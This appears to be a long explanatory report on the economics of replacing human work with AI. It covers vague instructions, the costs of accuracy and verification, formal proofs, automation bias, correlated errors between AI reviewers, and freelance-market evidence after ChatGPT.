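The benchmark probably exaggerates how much unclear or incomplete instructions hurt performance. It accepted only one intended result, and agents had five minutes and couldn't get answers to their questions. The models tested, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, are also no longer the strongest available. But the two GPT-5.6 models, which did best with complete instructions, ranked fourth and fifth out of five on average when instructions were unclear or incomplete. A high score on well-specified tasks is therefore a poor guide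 to how a model will handle vague ones.

Other studies also found that AI does worse when it has less information. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions for their professional tasks to an average of 42% of the original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reviews earlier work in which agents did worse when information was missing, but recovered part of the loss when they could ask questions.

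Not every gap matters, however. *LHAW* (2026) removes pieces of information from long tasks and sorts the gaps by their effects. Some make agents fail consistently, some make the results vary, and some do no harm because agents infer what is missing. An agent can infer that the furniture shop wants its descriptions in English, but the shop needs to say that the lawyer has banned the word "fireproof".

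The context results also show why substitution is easier when a task can be separated from a workflow. When context was unclear or missing, agents in *AM-Bench* processed about 66,600 more tokens (small chunks of text) per run than with complete instructions, probably because they had to find and compare possible sources. Poor context therefore raises the running cost as well as the error rate. A copywriter learns much of this context by working at the shop, and a task is harder to separate from her job when it is closely tied to her other tasks.

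### Why the last few errors cost the most

Software learns from past examples, but each further gain in accuracy takes more examples and more computing. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) built an economic model of this problem in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. They studied computer vision, in which software classifies images, because researchers have good data on what accuracy costs there.

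Their firm chooses how accurate to make its AI. If δ is the share of a task that depends on vision and r is the share of that visual work that AI saves, then:

Cost with AI = (1 − δr) × labor cost + cost of the AI system

More accuracy raises r and lowers the labor bill, but makes the system more expensive. To measure how quickly the cost rises, the researchers trained an existing image model further under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories. They then fitted this formula for the uncertainty that remains after the software has looked at an image:

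Remaining uncertainty = K × (α/D^a + β/T^b + σ/M^c + G)

D is the amount of data, T the number of training steps and M the size of the model. The other letters are constants that depend mostly on the number of categories. With two categories, b is about 0.4, so each halving of the training term takes about 5.7 times as many steps.

Work with little variation gets most of the benefit of automation from a cheap system, while varied work needs an expensive one. Li and colleagues compare a small training set-up with a medium one that uses four times the data and 100 times the computing. Moving from the small set-up to the medium one raises the share of visual labor saved from 80% to 91% when there are two categories, and from 35% to 75% when there are 500.

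### From accuracy to labor saved

Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to turn accuracy into working time. Suppose a radiologist has to choose among eight equally likely diagnoses. Three yes-or-no questions are enough, because each answer halves the possibilities. If AI narrows the choice to two equally likely diagnoses, one question remains, so AI has done two thirds of the work.

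Human experts aren't perfect either, so the model requires only their usual accuracy. If a typical radiologist leaves uncertainty worth 0.2 of a question, the share of labor saved is:

r = (initial uncertainty − uncertainty after AI) / (initial uncertainty − uncertainty experts leave) = (3 − 1) / (3 − 0.2) = 71%

When AI also leaves only 0.2, r reaches 1 and the visual part of the task is fully automated.

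The formula's weak point is its assumption that working time is proportional to the number of questions left. This assumption rests largely on psychology experiments in which people took longer to react when they had more options. But a radiologist with two diagnoses left still has to open the scan and study it, and may want to check that AI was right to rule out the other six. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving radiologists AI predictions did not always improve their diagnoses. The formula probably overstates the labor saved by partial automation.

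### A bakery and the arithmetic of scale

In an earlier paper from 2024, several of the same researchers examined whether a small bakery should automate the inspection of its ingredients. Stackpole's *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?* gives the figures. Five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend 6% of their time checking food quality, so a system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year.

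The newer paper puts the engineering cost of a vision system at $2.14 million to build and $295,000 a year to maintain. Over an assumed life of five years, with future costs discounted at 5% a year, the total is about $3.5 million. The bakery would save about $65,000 over the same period, so at least 54 such bakeries would have to share the system to cover the engineering cost alone.

Li and colleagues repeated this kind of calculation for 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations. The "domain experts" who supplied information about the tasks were 3,778 respondents on a survey website who had at least two years of work experience and said they knew the occupation. An average of ten people per task estimated how often workers make mistakes, and these estimates set the accuracy that AI had to reach. GPT-4o estimated how many decisions and categories each task involved, and five researchers reviewed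 its answers.

If every firm builds its own systems, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of labor pay for visual work, with 8.4 percentage points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, leaving only a few very large employers that would. If all the firms in an industry group share one system for each task, automation becomes worthwhile for 96.7% of pay for visual work. With one system for the whole economy, this rises to 99.6%, but that is less than 4% of all US labor pay because most work isn't visual.

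The jump depends on the model's assumption that the same task in the same occupation is identical across firms, so a shared system needs no adapting. The model therefore estimates the value of perfect standardization without measuring how standardized visual work is. The firm-level figure is also uncertain. The 2024 paper found that 23% of pay for visual tasks was worth automating, about twice the newer estimate. The engineering costs in the newer estimate come from a single IBM project that forecast time series and did not involve images.

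Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the lasting outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this when each firm builds its own system, but when the whole economy shares one, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 percentage points. Even partial systems shared across whole industry groups would do 93% of the visual work on average, leaving little for people.

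Even when an industry group shares its systems, variety in a task can make less of it worth automating. Visual tasks take up 24.4% of an airport security screener's time, and nearly all of this is worth automating. They take up 13.2% of a zoologist's time, but only 5.9% is worth automating, and only partially, because identifying animals involves more than 250 categories.

The screener result seems too simple, however. It treats watching for dangerous people whose pictures are on display as a task with one category, but that hardly describes matching faces in a crowd. It also leaves out the harm from missing a weapon, since AI only has to match the usual human error rate.

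### What changes with language models

Li and colleagues argue that their reasoning extends to language models. The diminishing returns do carry over, at least for the companies that train the models, but a firm that uses an existing model avoids most of the set-up cost. In their model of computer vision, a firm pays for eight separate judgments to label each image, 1,000 initial rounds of training and a team of engineers. A shop that wants product descriptions can write instructions for a general language model and paste in a few examples. The developer has spread the cost of training over millions of users, so the shop's situation is close to the case where the whole economy shares one system.

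Automation still has some set-up cost, but a task no longer has to occupy hundreds of workers before automating it saves money, so high volume matters less than it did for the bakery. The bakers could now photograph a sack of flour and ask a general model about it, although the answer might not be reliable enough.

The entropy measure is harder to apply to a claim summary than to a vision system, which chooses from a fixed list of categories. A summary can be good in many different ways, so nobody can say how many yes-or-no questions a half-right one has answered. An adjuster may also need longer to repair a bad draft than to write her own. The firm also has less control over accuracy. It can choose a better model or pay for more attempts, but the developer decides how much to spend on training.

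### Agents and loosely specified work

If agents could handle any vague request, standardization would matter much less. They are getting better at long and varied work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its coding agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

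Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring is more repetitive, which fits the idea that standardization helps. But serving code also has clear requirements, so difficulty probably explains part of the gap. Difficulty may also explain part of the gap in an older comparison from OpenAI, in which GPT-5.2 scored 77% on structured science problems and 25% on open-ended research questions.

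In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. A researcher therefore does much of the standardizing before the agent starts, by turning a vague aim into a clear assignment.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents tests by the evaluation organization METR on work that is harder to define. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The staff who judged the evaluations design such tests professionally,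 so their standard was high. Still, both tasks involve requirements that even an expert would struggle to write down.

Task variety alone is becoming a weaker barrier to substitution, because agents can do many different tasks when somebody explains each one properly. They do much worse when nobody can say what a good result would be. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, where the work must also be acceptable to a paying client.

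### Redesigning work to suit AI

Firms can standardize a task before they automate it. Exposure ratings don't account for this because they are based on how people do tasks now.

Designers at the furniture shop might send the copywriter a photograph and a few remarks, and she would ask about anything missing. To prepare for automation, the shop could replace these messages with a form that has required fields for dimensions, materials and care. A template would fix the order and length of each description, and a list of banned claims would replace the lawyer's occasional warnings. The form supplies the context, the template the goal and the list the constraints. Huang, Li and colleagues recommend that users state constraints and goals first, because agents rarely ask when constraints are unclear.

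Practical guides give similar advice. Columbia Engineering's *Map Out Your Workflows* recommends making rules and data explicit, so that agents don't have to guess what "done" means, and redesigning any process where people copy information by hand. The Australian government's *Redesign your workflow* advises businesses to test a new process, including how it handles wrong or missing inputs, before they build any AI, and then to write the specification and run a pilot.

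BCG's *Scaling AI Requires New Processes, Not Just New Tools* describes an industrial goods company that standardized its quote-to-order process, the steps between a customer's request for a price and a confirmed order. The company also linked its separate computer systems and used AI agents throughout the process. BCG says this is cutting labor costs by 30% to 40%. Faster quotes, and replies to requests that nobody had handled before, are also bringing in tens of millions of dollars in extra revenue.

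BCG is a consultancy that sells this kind of advice, and it doesn't name the company. Its figures also don't separate the effect of AI from the effect of improving the process. Clear forms and linked systems would have saved human staff time too, and made it easier to give the work to lower-paid or less experienced people.

Standardizing also moves some work to other people. The designer who used to send a photograph now fills in a form, and if that takes her ten minutes, the shop saves less than it seems to. Unusual products, such as a chair made from a salvaged church door, may not fit the template, so the shop has to accept dull descriptions, add fields to the form or ask the copywriter to write those descriptions herself.

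## How cheap must checking be, and who can do it?

With a template, the furniture shop can see at once whether a product description has the right length and covers care instructions. But to check whether the chair is really oak, somebody has to compare the text with the specification sheet and, if the sheet might be wrong, with the chair.

As in the GDPval comparison, using AI and checking its output saves money only if the check costs less than the cost of the human work multiplied by AI's success rate. For work that costs $100 by hand, a check can cost up to $90 if AI is right 90% of the time, but only $50 if it is right half the time. Checking therefore has to be cheaper than doing the work, but it doesn't have to be nearly free. For some output, checking costs at least as much as doing the work by hand.

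### Why some output is easier to check than to make

An art director can see in two seconds whether an illustration suits a magazine cover, even if an illustrator would need two days to paint it. She can judge it that quickly because everything she cares about is visible. A glance isn't enough to check a diagram of the heart in a nursing textbook, because the diagram would look just as convincing with two valves swapped.

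How easy a proof is to check depends on its form. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Anthropic's AI model Claude has now written a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. It took 11 days to write and runs to 13 million lines, which nobody has to read. A mathematician only needs to confirm that the final statement and its definitions express Fermat's theorem.

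A market forecast is hard to check because the answer doesn't exist yet. If an analyst predicts that copper will be more expensive in five years, her employer has to wait five years to check. Even then, one result is weak evidence of how good the forecast was, because an analyst who gave a 70% chance of a rise wasn't necessarily wrong if the price didn't rise.

A reader can check a literature review's citations by opening every cited paper and seeing whether it supports the claim, but this takes hours of reading. To find out whether the review left out an important study, she has to repeat the search, which can take as much work as doing the review.

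How much effort checking takes also depends on who does it. A bilingual colleague can assess a short translation in minutes, but a buyer who doesn't know the language can't tell a fluent mistake from a correct sentence.

### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, builds a theory on the gap between making and checking. Each task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. It also has a cost to verify:

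Cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn whether a result is good. It is milliseconds for code that won't run and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience makes checking easier because an expert can often predict the outcome.

For example, suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has 10 units of experience. If the result comes in after six minutes, checking costs $1. If it takes a working year of 2,000 hours, checking costs $20,000. An expert with twice the experience would halve both costs at the same wage, but would raise them by 40% if she earned 2.8 times as much.

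In the theory, firms automate a task when automating it costs less than the wage. They can verify it when checking it costs less than their verification budget, the most they are willing to pay. These two limits create four zones. The zone names below come from the paper, while the tasks are illustrations.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | A programmer converts the dates in a database to a new format |
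| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | A market analyst writes a five-year forecast of copper prices |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | A reporter persuades a reluctant witness to speak on the record |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | A diplomat judges whether a rival government is bluffing |

The reporter's editor can easily verify her success by phoning the witness, even though AI would struggle to achieve it. The copper forecast is worrying because AI can write a polished one for almost nothing, and the firm saves the analyst's wage now but may not discover for years that the forecast was bad. The paper predicts that competition will push firms to use AI for such work anyway, especially if somebody else would bear most of the loss.

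It also predicts that the Runaway Risk Zone will grow, because computing power expands much faster than people's capacity to check. The paper defines a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. This gap can understate the size of the Runaway Risk Zone. If AI can do 60 out of 100 tasks and people can verify 50, but only 40 are in both groups, the gap is 10 percentage points, while 20 tasks are in the zone.

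The formula for the cost to verify is the weakest part of the theory. It charges the expert's wage for the whole delay, although checking a copper forecast doesn't take her five years of work. The paper's justification is that she remains responsible for the outcome throughout. But this is a cost of risk, which belongs with the error cost, and it doesn't explain why a literature review is expensive to check when all the sources are available today.

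### What would test the theory

The paper does not measure its two costs. It notes that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. That fits the theory, but mistakes in those products also did little harm, and developers had plenty of examples to train on.

A proper test would measure the cost of checking for several hundred tasks, then track how many hours of human work employers pay for on each. It would have to compare tasks that AI does equally well. Quick feedback makes a task easier both for AI to learn and for people to check, so without that comparison nobody could tell which of these led employers to replace human work with AI.

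Firms that improve their checks while keeping the same AI model would provide cleaner evidence. If a software company writes thorough tests for an old program, the theory predicts that it will hand more work on that program to the same AI. Researchers would also need to define their categories in advance, because the paper counts a check as "execution" once a machine can do it, which makes it easy to explain away cases where verification turned out to take little effort.

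### What software tests catch and miss

Software is a good place to study checking because developers check their work in ways that range from a quick look to a mathematical proof. Their most common tool is the automated test, which runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test for an online shop might apply a 20% discount code to a $100 table and check that the price drops to $80. A computer can rerun thousands of these tests after every change, so they are good at catching crashes, wrong answers and new code that breaks old features.

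Tests miss whatever their writers didn't think of. If a customer can enter the discount code twice and pay $64, the test above still passes. The software works as written but breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave, which programmers call a logic bug. Logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). Ordinary tests also don't measure whether the next developer can understand the code.

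The faults that tests miss have a large effect on cost. Suppose a developer costs $100 an hour and takes four hours to change a program. Each AI attempt costs $5 and succeeds half the time, and each round of tests costs $1. If the tests fail, the AI tries again. Once the tests pass, a developer spends an hour reviewing the result, catches any remaining fault, and makes the change by hand if there was one.

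| Automated check | Average cost per change | Developer's time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $305 | 3 hours |
| Tests that catch 60% of bad attempts | $223 | 2.1 hours |
| A check that catches every bad attempt | $12 | None |

Tests that catch 60% of bad attempts reduce the cost by about a quarter. A complete check reduces it by 96%, because nobody has to review the code. The example assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it is too optimistic for an AI that keeps making the same mistake.

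With the imperfect tests, a developer spends about half as much time on each change as she would by hand. Total hours would hold steady only if the company wanted nearly 1.9 times as many changes. Most companies have long lists of software improvements to make, so such an increase is more plausible for developers than for payslip writers. But much of the remaining job is reviewing, which is how Spotify already describes most of its developers' work.

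### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

In a software project, a maintainer decides which changes to merge into the shared code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that judges code by whether a maintainer would merge it. Lu, Pan and colleagues argued that earlier benchmarks had shown that models can write correct code, and that the open question was whether the code is good.

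Correct code can still make a project harder to maintain. For example, an agent might copy an existing function instead of reusing it, and every test would pass. A year later, a developer might fix a bug in one copy without knowing about the other. The maintainer who accepts the agent's code has to deal with problems like this, so she has reason to be stricter than the tests.

FrontierCode gives agents real problems from open-source projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version graded the results using tests that the agents couldn't see and a scoring guide written by maintainers. The guide covered whether the change works, breaks nothing else, is cleanly written, and follows the project's conventions.

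Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The next month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in its comparison. Even a leading model therefore falls well short of the benchmark's standard, although the benchmark has favored hard problems and everyday changes are probably easier to get right.

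A company can't tell from the score how much review it will need. For the benchmark, maintainers wrote down their standards in advance, but a maintainer at work has to read an unfamiliar change and notice what is wrong with it. If she needs an hour's reading to tell whether a change belongs to the good half or the bad half, she has to spend that hour on every change.

### What machine-checked proofs change

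A test covers one input, while a proof can cover every input of a certain kind. In formal verification, somebody states a property that a program should have, writes a mathematical proof that it does, and has another program check the proof. This used to be too expensive for most software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took years of expert work to verify even though it has only about 8,700 lines of code.

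AI is suited to writing proofs even if it makes many mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that the checker rejects any invalid proof, and the AI has to try again. Errors therefore use more computing time but hardly affect the reliability of the final proof. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he would trust AI code with such a proof over handwritten code.

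In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied this to 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). They started from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails, and turned 239 of them into general statements. Each says that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program must finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check in its own code.

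Claude wrote the proofs and a program called Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that during this work Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

Each guarantee covers only a particular way of calling a library, in a program that does one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. The guarantees also don't rule out all bugs, since a library for unpacking compressed files could meet the condition and still return the wrong file every time.

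A proof can cover much more than crashes, but then people have more to specify. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. People have to check one line for every 250 lines of proof, which is far less work than checking the proof itself, but 26,000 lines is still a lot of difficult reading.

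### Checking that the property is the right one

A valid proof of the wrong property is useless. Tolmach and Klaus describe researchers who asked an AI to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. In its translation, the AI restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

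The other studies they cite suggest that this problem is common. Lean could read 89.5% of the graduate-level mathematical statements that one AI agent produced, but only 60.5% of the statements had the right meaning. Leading models' descriptions of real software systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but only around 46% on matching the actual code. In one case, Claude essentially reproduced a design from a published paper instead of describing how the program worked.

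Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they stand to gain if experts are needed. But people who use these methods report the same difficulty. Category Labs reports in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that its first proof for a blockchain program covered only a simplified model of the balance checks. The team had to prove separately that the real code behaved like the model.

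When a team translates a program into another language, the right property to check is already available, because the old version defines what the new one should do. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* used the original this way to translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook and prove that the translations were faithful. AI completed 97% of them on its own. People spent about two days on six very hard ones, after which AI finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the job would have taken people almost three years of work.

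AI should therefore replace more human work in converting old software than in building new software. In new projects, proofs can remove much of the work of reviewing code, but somebody who understands the business still has to say what the code should do. For example, that person has to specify that a customer can use a discount code only once, because the checker can't supply a missing rule.

### How well people check AI

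Most work has no proof checker, so an employer has to rely on people to check AI output. The earlier cost comparison showed that a worker may knowingly delegate to AI without checking. Over-reliance is a different problem, in which the worker looks at the output but trusts it too much.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

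When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, this fell to 20% for the least experienced, 25% for the moderately experienced and 46% for the most experienced.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a guide to AI in mammography, because the researchers planted the errors and current systems are better. But doctors can still be misled by AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors then diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three cases scored 73%, while those who received unaltered recommendations scored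 85%.

That trial was small and used an older model, but it suggests that telling people to be careful isn't enough. Better AI could also make the problem worse. A checker who finds a mistake in every third document has a reason to keep reading closely, but may stop doing so when only one in a thousand contains a mistake.

Employers could ask checkers to reach their own conclusion before they see AI's. A radiologist who rates an image first can't copy AI's rating. But she has then done the whole task, so checking costs about as much as having her do the work without AI. AI might still improve accuracy, which can be a good reason to use it, but it wouldn't replace her.

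Checking only a sample takes less work. If 5% of the furniture shop's descriptions are wrong, someone who carefully checks 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the checker finds one, the shop learns that something is wrong with its process, but most of the bad descriptions still go online. Sampling works for product descriptions, where a single mistake does little harm, but not for dosage leaflets.

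### When AI checks AI

A second AI can read every description for a few cents, without the lapses that boredom causes in human checkers. For an insurance claim, it could compare the summary with every page in the file and flag a missing clause. But it may make the same mistakes as the first. If both models misread a handwritten 1 as a 7, the adjuster will be more confident in the wrong number because they agree.

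In the earlier cost comparison, AI gets 10% of dosage leaflets wrong, a missed error costs $10,000, and a person can write the leaflet for $120, including the cost of her mistakes. Suppose two AI reviewers replace the human checker at $0.10 each, and each catches 80% of errors when working alone.

| Share of the first reviewer's missed errors that the second also misses | Leaflets that go out wrong | Cost per leaflet |
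|---|---|---|
| 20%, if their errors are independent | 0.4% | $42 |
| 60% | 1.2% | $122 |
| 100%, if they have the same blind spots | 2% | $202 |

AI would be far cheaper than the person if the reviewers were independent, but slightly more expensive with a 60% overlap in errors, even though each reviewer is equally good in both cases. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* assumes a large penalty for such shared errors but doesn't measure it.

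*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. As a rough comparison, two people who both guessed wrong at random on a question with four options would give the same answer a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying a competitor's model to check the first therefore helps less than it might seem to.

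These figures come from models answering questions, not reviewing work, so the 60% can't be used directly in the table. The evidence on reviewing is more limited. In one of the studies that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written software specifications. Such judges are useful for filtering a first draft, but are a poor final check if the faults are expensive.

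How a firm uses an AI reviewer may matter as much as which model it buys. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that engineers at Category Labs found leading models often missed bugs in ordinary code review but caught them when asked to prove the code correct. A proof has to account for every case, so the model can't skim as it can in a review. This is one team's experience, reported without error rates. More elaborate methods don't always work better, either. When Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, the simplest ones worked best.

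AI reviewers are most useful when a person or a machine can quickly confirm what they find. If a reviewer reports that a customer can use a discount code twice, a developer can try it in a minute. If it reports that a literature review misses an important paper, the author can look the paper up. But when the reviewer finds no mistakes, nobody can confirm as quickly that there are none, and the employer has to decide how much harm an undetected mistake would do.

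## When do buyers accept output that is only good enough?

A product description can be free of mistakes and still be dull. Whether the furniture shop accepts a dull description depends on how much more it would earn with a lively one and how much more the lively one would cost.

### Quality, price and a minimum

Suppose a copywriter's product descriptions score 90 out of 100 for quality and cost $15 each, while AI's score 70 and cost 10 cents. The copywriter is worth hiring only if the extra 20 points bring in at least $14.90 per description. They might for a sofa on the front page, but probably not for a footstool that sells twice a year.

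Most buyers also have a minimum quality below which they won't take the work even for free. Among the options that meet it, the buyer picks the one with the largest V(q) − p, where V(q) is what quality q is worth to the buyer and p is the price. If the shop's minimum is 60, it will give none of its work to AI that scores 55 but may give nearly all of it to AI that scores 65. Minimums differ from buyer to buyer, so a whole market switches to AI less abruptly than a single shop does.

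Extra quality is worth little when people use the output briefly or barely look at it. A shop uses a weekend sale banner for two days but may keep its logo for ten years. Flaws in internal documents matter less because a colleague who can't follow the minutes of a meeting can ask someone who was there. When a buyer needs many pieces, each one gets little attention and the savings add up. Saving $14.90 on each of 2,000 descriptions a year comes to almost $30,000.

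Low prices also attract people who would never have hired anyone, such as a man who has AI write a birthday poem for his aunt. Counts of how often people use AI for a task therefore overstate how much paid work it replaces.

### When somebody else puts up with the result

Often one person chooses the output and another uses it. Suppose a company saves $4 on each phone call by having AI answer, but the average caller wastes time worth $5. The company and its callers are worse off overall, but if each lost customer costs the company $200 in profit, it still gains as long as fewer than 2% of calls drive a customer away. An online shop has to worry about reaching that 2%, while a water company with no competitors hardly does.

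The same thing happens inside firms. Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, reports that Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, complained that coworkers are left to deal with unreviewed AI output. If an employee saves an hour by sending an unread AI report to five colleagues, and each spends half an hour working out what it means, the firm loses an hour and a half overall.

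A buyer's acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the work is good enough for the people who have to use it.

### Why a firm may stop paying for excellent work

Even an employer who would benefit from excellent work may settle for less. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, a discussion paper from the IZA@LISER network of labor economists, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) show how AI could cause this by making satisfactory work much easier but excellent work only a little easier.

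In their model, a worker chooses high or low effort, and the firm can't see which. High effort always produces good output, worth y to the firm. Low effort produces good output with probability q and otherwise produces nothing of value. The firm can withhold pay when the output is bad, but it can't fine the worker. To get high effort, it has to offer a wage w for good output that makes high effort the better choice for her:

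w − cost of high effort ≥ qw − cost of low effort

To get high effort, the firm must pay a wage at least equal to the difference between the costs of high and low effort, divided by 1 − q. The wage must also be high enough to keep the worker from leaving for her next-best option. If the firm accepts low effort, the wage only has to cover the value of that option plus the cost of low effort.

When AI lowers the cost of low effort by more than it lowers the cost of high effort, the gap between the two costs widens, which can raise the wage needed for high effort. In an invented example, good output is worth 100, low effort succeeds 70% of the time and the worker's next-best option is worth 5.

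| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of high effort to the worker | 20 | 18 |
| Cost of low effort to the worker | 8 | 2 |
| Wage needed for high effort | 40 | 53.3 |
| Profit with high effort | **60** | 46.7 |
| Profit with low effort | 57 | **63** |

With AI, the firm switches from paying for high effort to offering a low-effort job that pays 7. Its profit rises by 3, but the worker's pay minus the cost of her effort falls from 20 to 5. Fahn and colleagues call this a move from a good job to a bad one.

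The firm can lose too. If the worker's next-best option is worth 12 instead of 5, the firm's profit drops from 60 to 56, and it would rather nobody used AI. But employers find it hard to stop quiet chatbot use, so the firm has to accept the wider gap and redesign the job around it.

The model describes contracts between employers and workers, not purchases of finished output, and the worker keeps her task. It matters for substitution because a job that requires only satisfactory, standardized work is easier to hand to AI later. Fahn and colleagues don't test the model on data. Their key assumption comes from earlier studies in which AI helped weaker workers most. If newer AI models cut the effort of excellent work by as much as they cut the effort of passable work, the gap in effort between the two would stop widening, and employers would no longer have this reason to settle for passable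 work.

### The first months after ChatGPT

Freelance websites provide early evidence of what buyers will accept, because clients hire for one small job at a time and can choose not to hire for the next. Three studies measured what happened soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022: *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024), *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024), and *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025).

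| Study | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | About 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, January 2022 to April 2023 | Writers and editors against freelancers in less affected occupations | 2% fewer jobs a month and 5.2% lower earnings |
| Demirci and colleagues | 1.2 million job posts on an unnamed platform, July 2021 to July 2023 | Writing, software and engineering against data entry, audio and video | 21% fewer posts within eight months |
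| Teutloff and colleagues | Job posts on a leading platform, in 116 groups of skills | Skills that ChatGPT can replace against their expected trend | 20% to 50% fewer posts |

The results are closer than they look. Hui and colleagues counted jobs that freelancers got, while the others counted job posts, many of which never lead to a hire. Award rates were as low as 25% on the platform Demirci and colleagues studied. Their comparison group also includes data entry, which they class as manual although language models can do much of it. If AI also reduced demand for data entry, the true fall in writing and coding posts was larger than 21%.

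Posts for writing fell most in the data, by 30%, followed by software and web development at 21% and engineering at 10%. After image generators came out, posts for graphic design fell 18% and those for 3D modeling fell 16%, compared with the same manual group.

The details fit the idea that buyers turned to AI for their least demanding work. Teutloff and colleagues found the sharpest drop in jobs lasting one to three weeks. In a review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the remaining jobs in exposed categories tended to be more complex and better paid, as one would expect if clients stopped posting the simple ones. Demand for novices fell even in fields that gained from AI, although overall demand grew by 24% for machine-learning programming and nearly tripled for chatbot development.

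Hui and colleagues found no sign that past performance, earnings or skill protected freelancers from AI, and some evidence that top freelancers lost more. This fits less well with the idea that AI took only the work where quality hardly mattered, because the best freelancers should then have been safe. Perhaps many clients had been buying more quality than they needed because there was no cheap way to buy less.

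Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, used data on every job post and bid on a large platform from September 2021 to August 2023. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, the number of jobs fell more than the number of freelancers bidding, so each job drew more bids. Some writers moved into programming with ChatGPT's help, and those with good ratings and earnings were the most likely to do so.

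Shun Yiu, Robert Seamans and colleagues tracked 312,143 freelancers and found that total contracts and earnings on the platform held steady while many newcomers joined, Knowledge at Wharton reports. Writers could still have lost heavily if other fields grew, and pay per person could have fallen if more people shared the work.

All of this is now history. It records how clients reacted to ChatGPT when it was new, with models far weaker than today's.

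### Do clients still pay more for better people?

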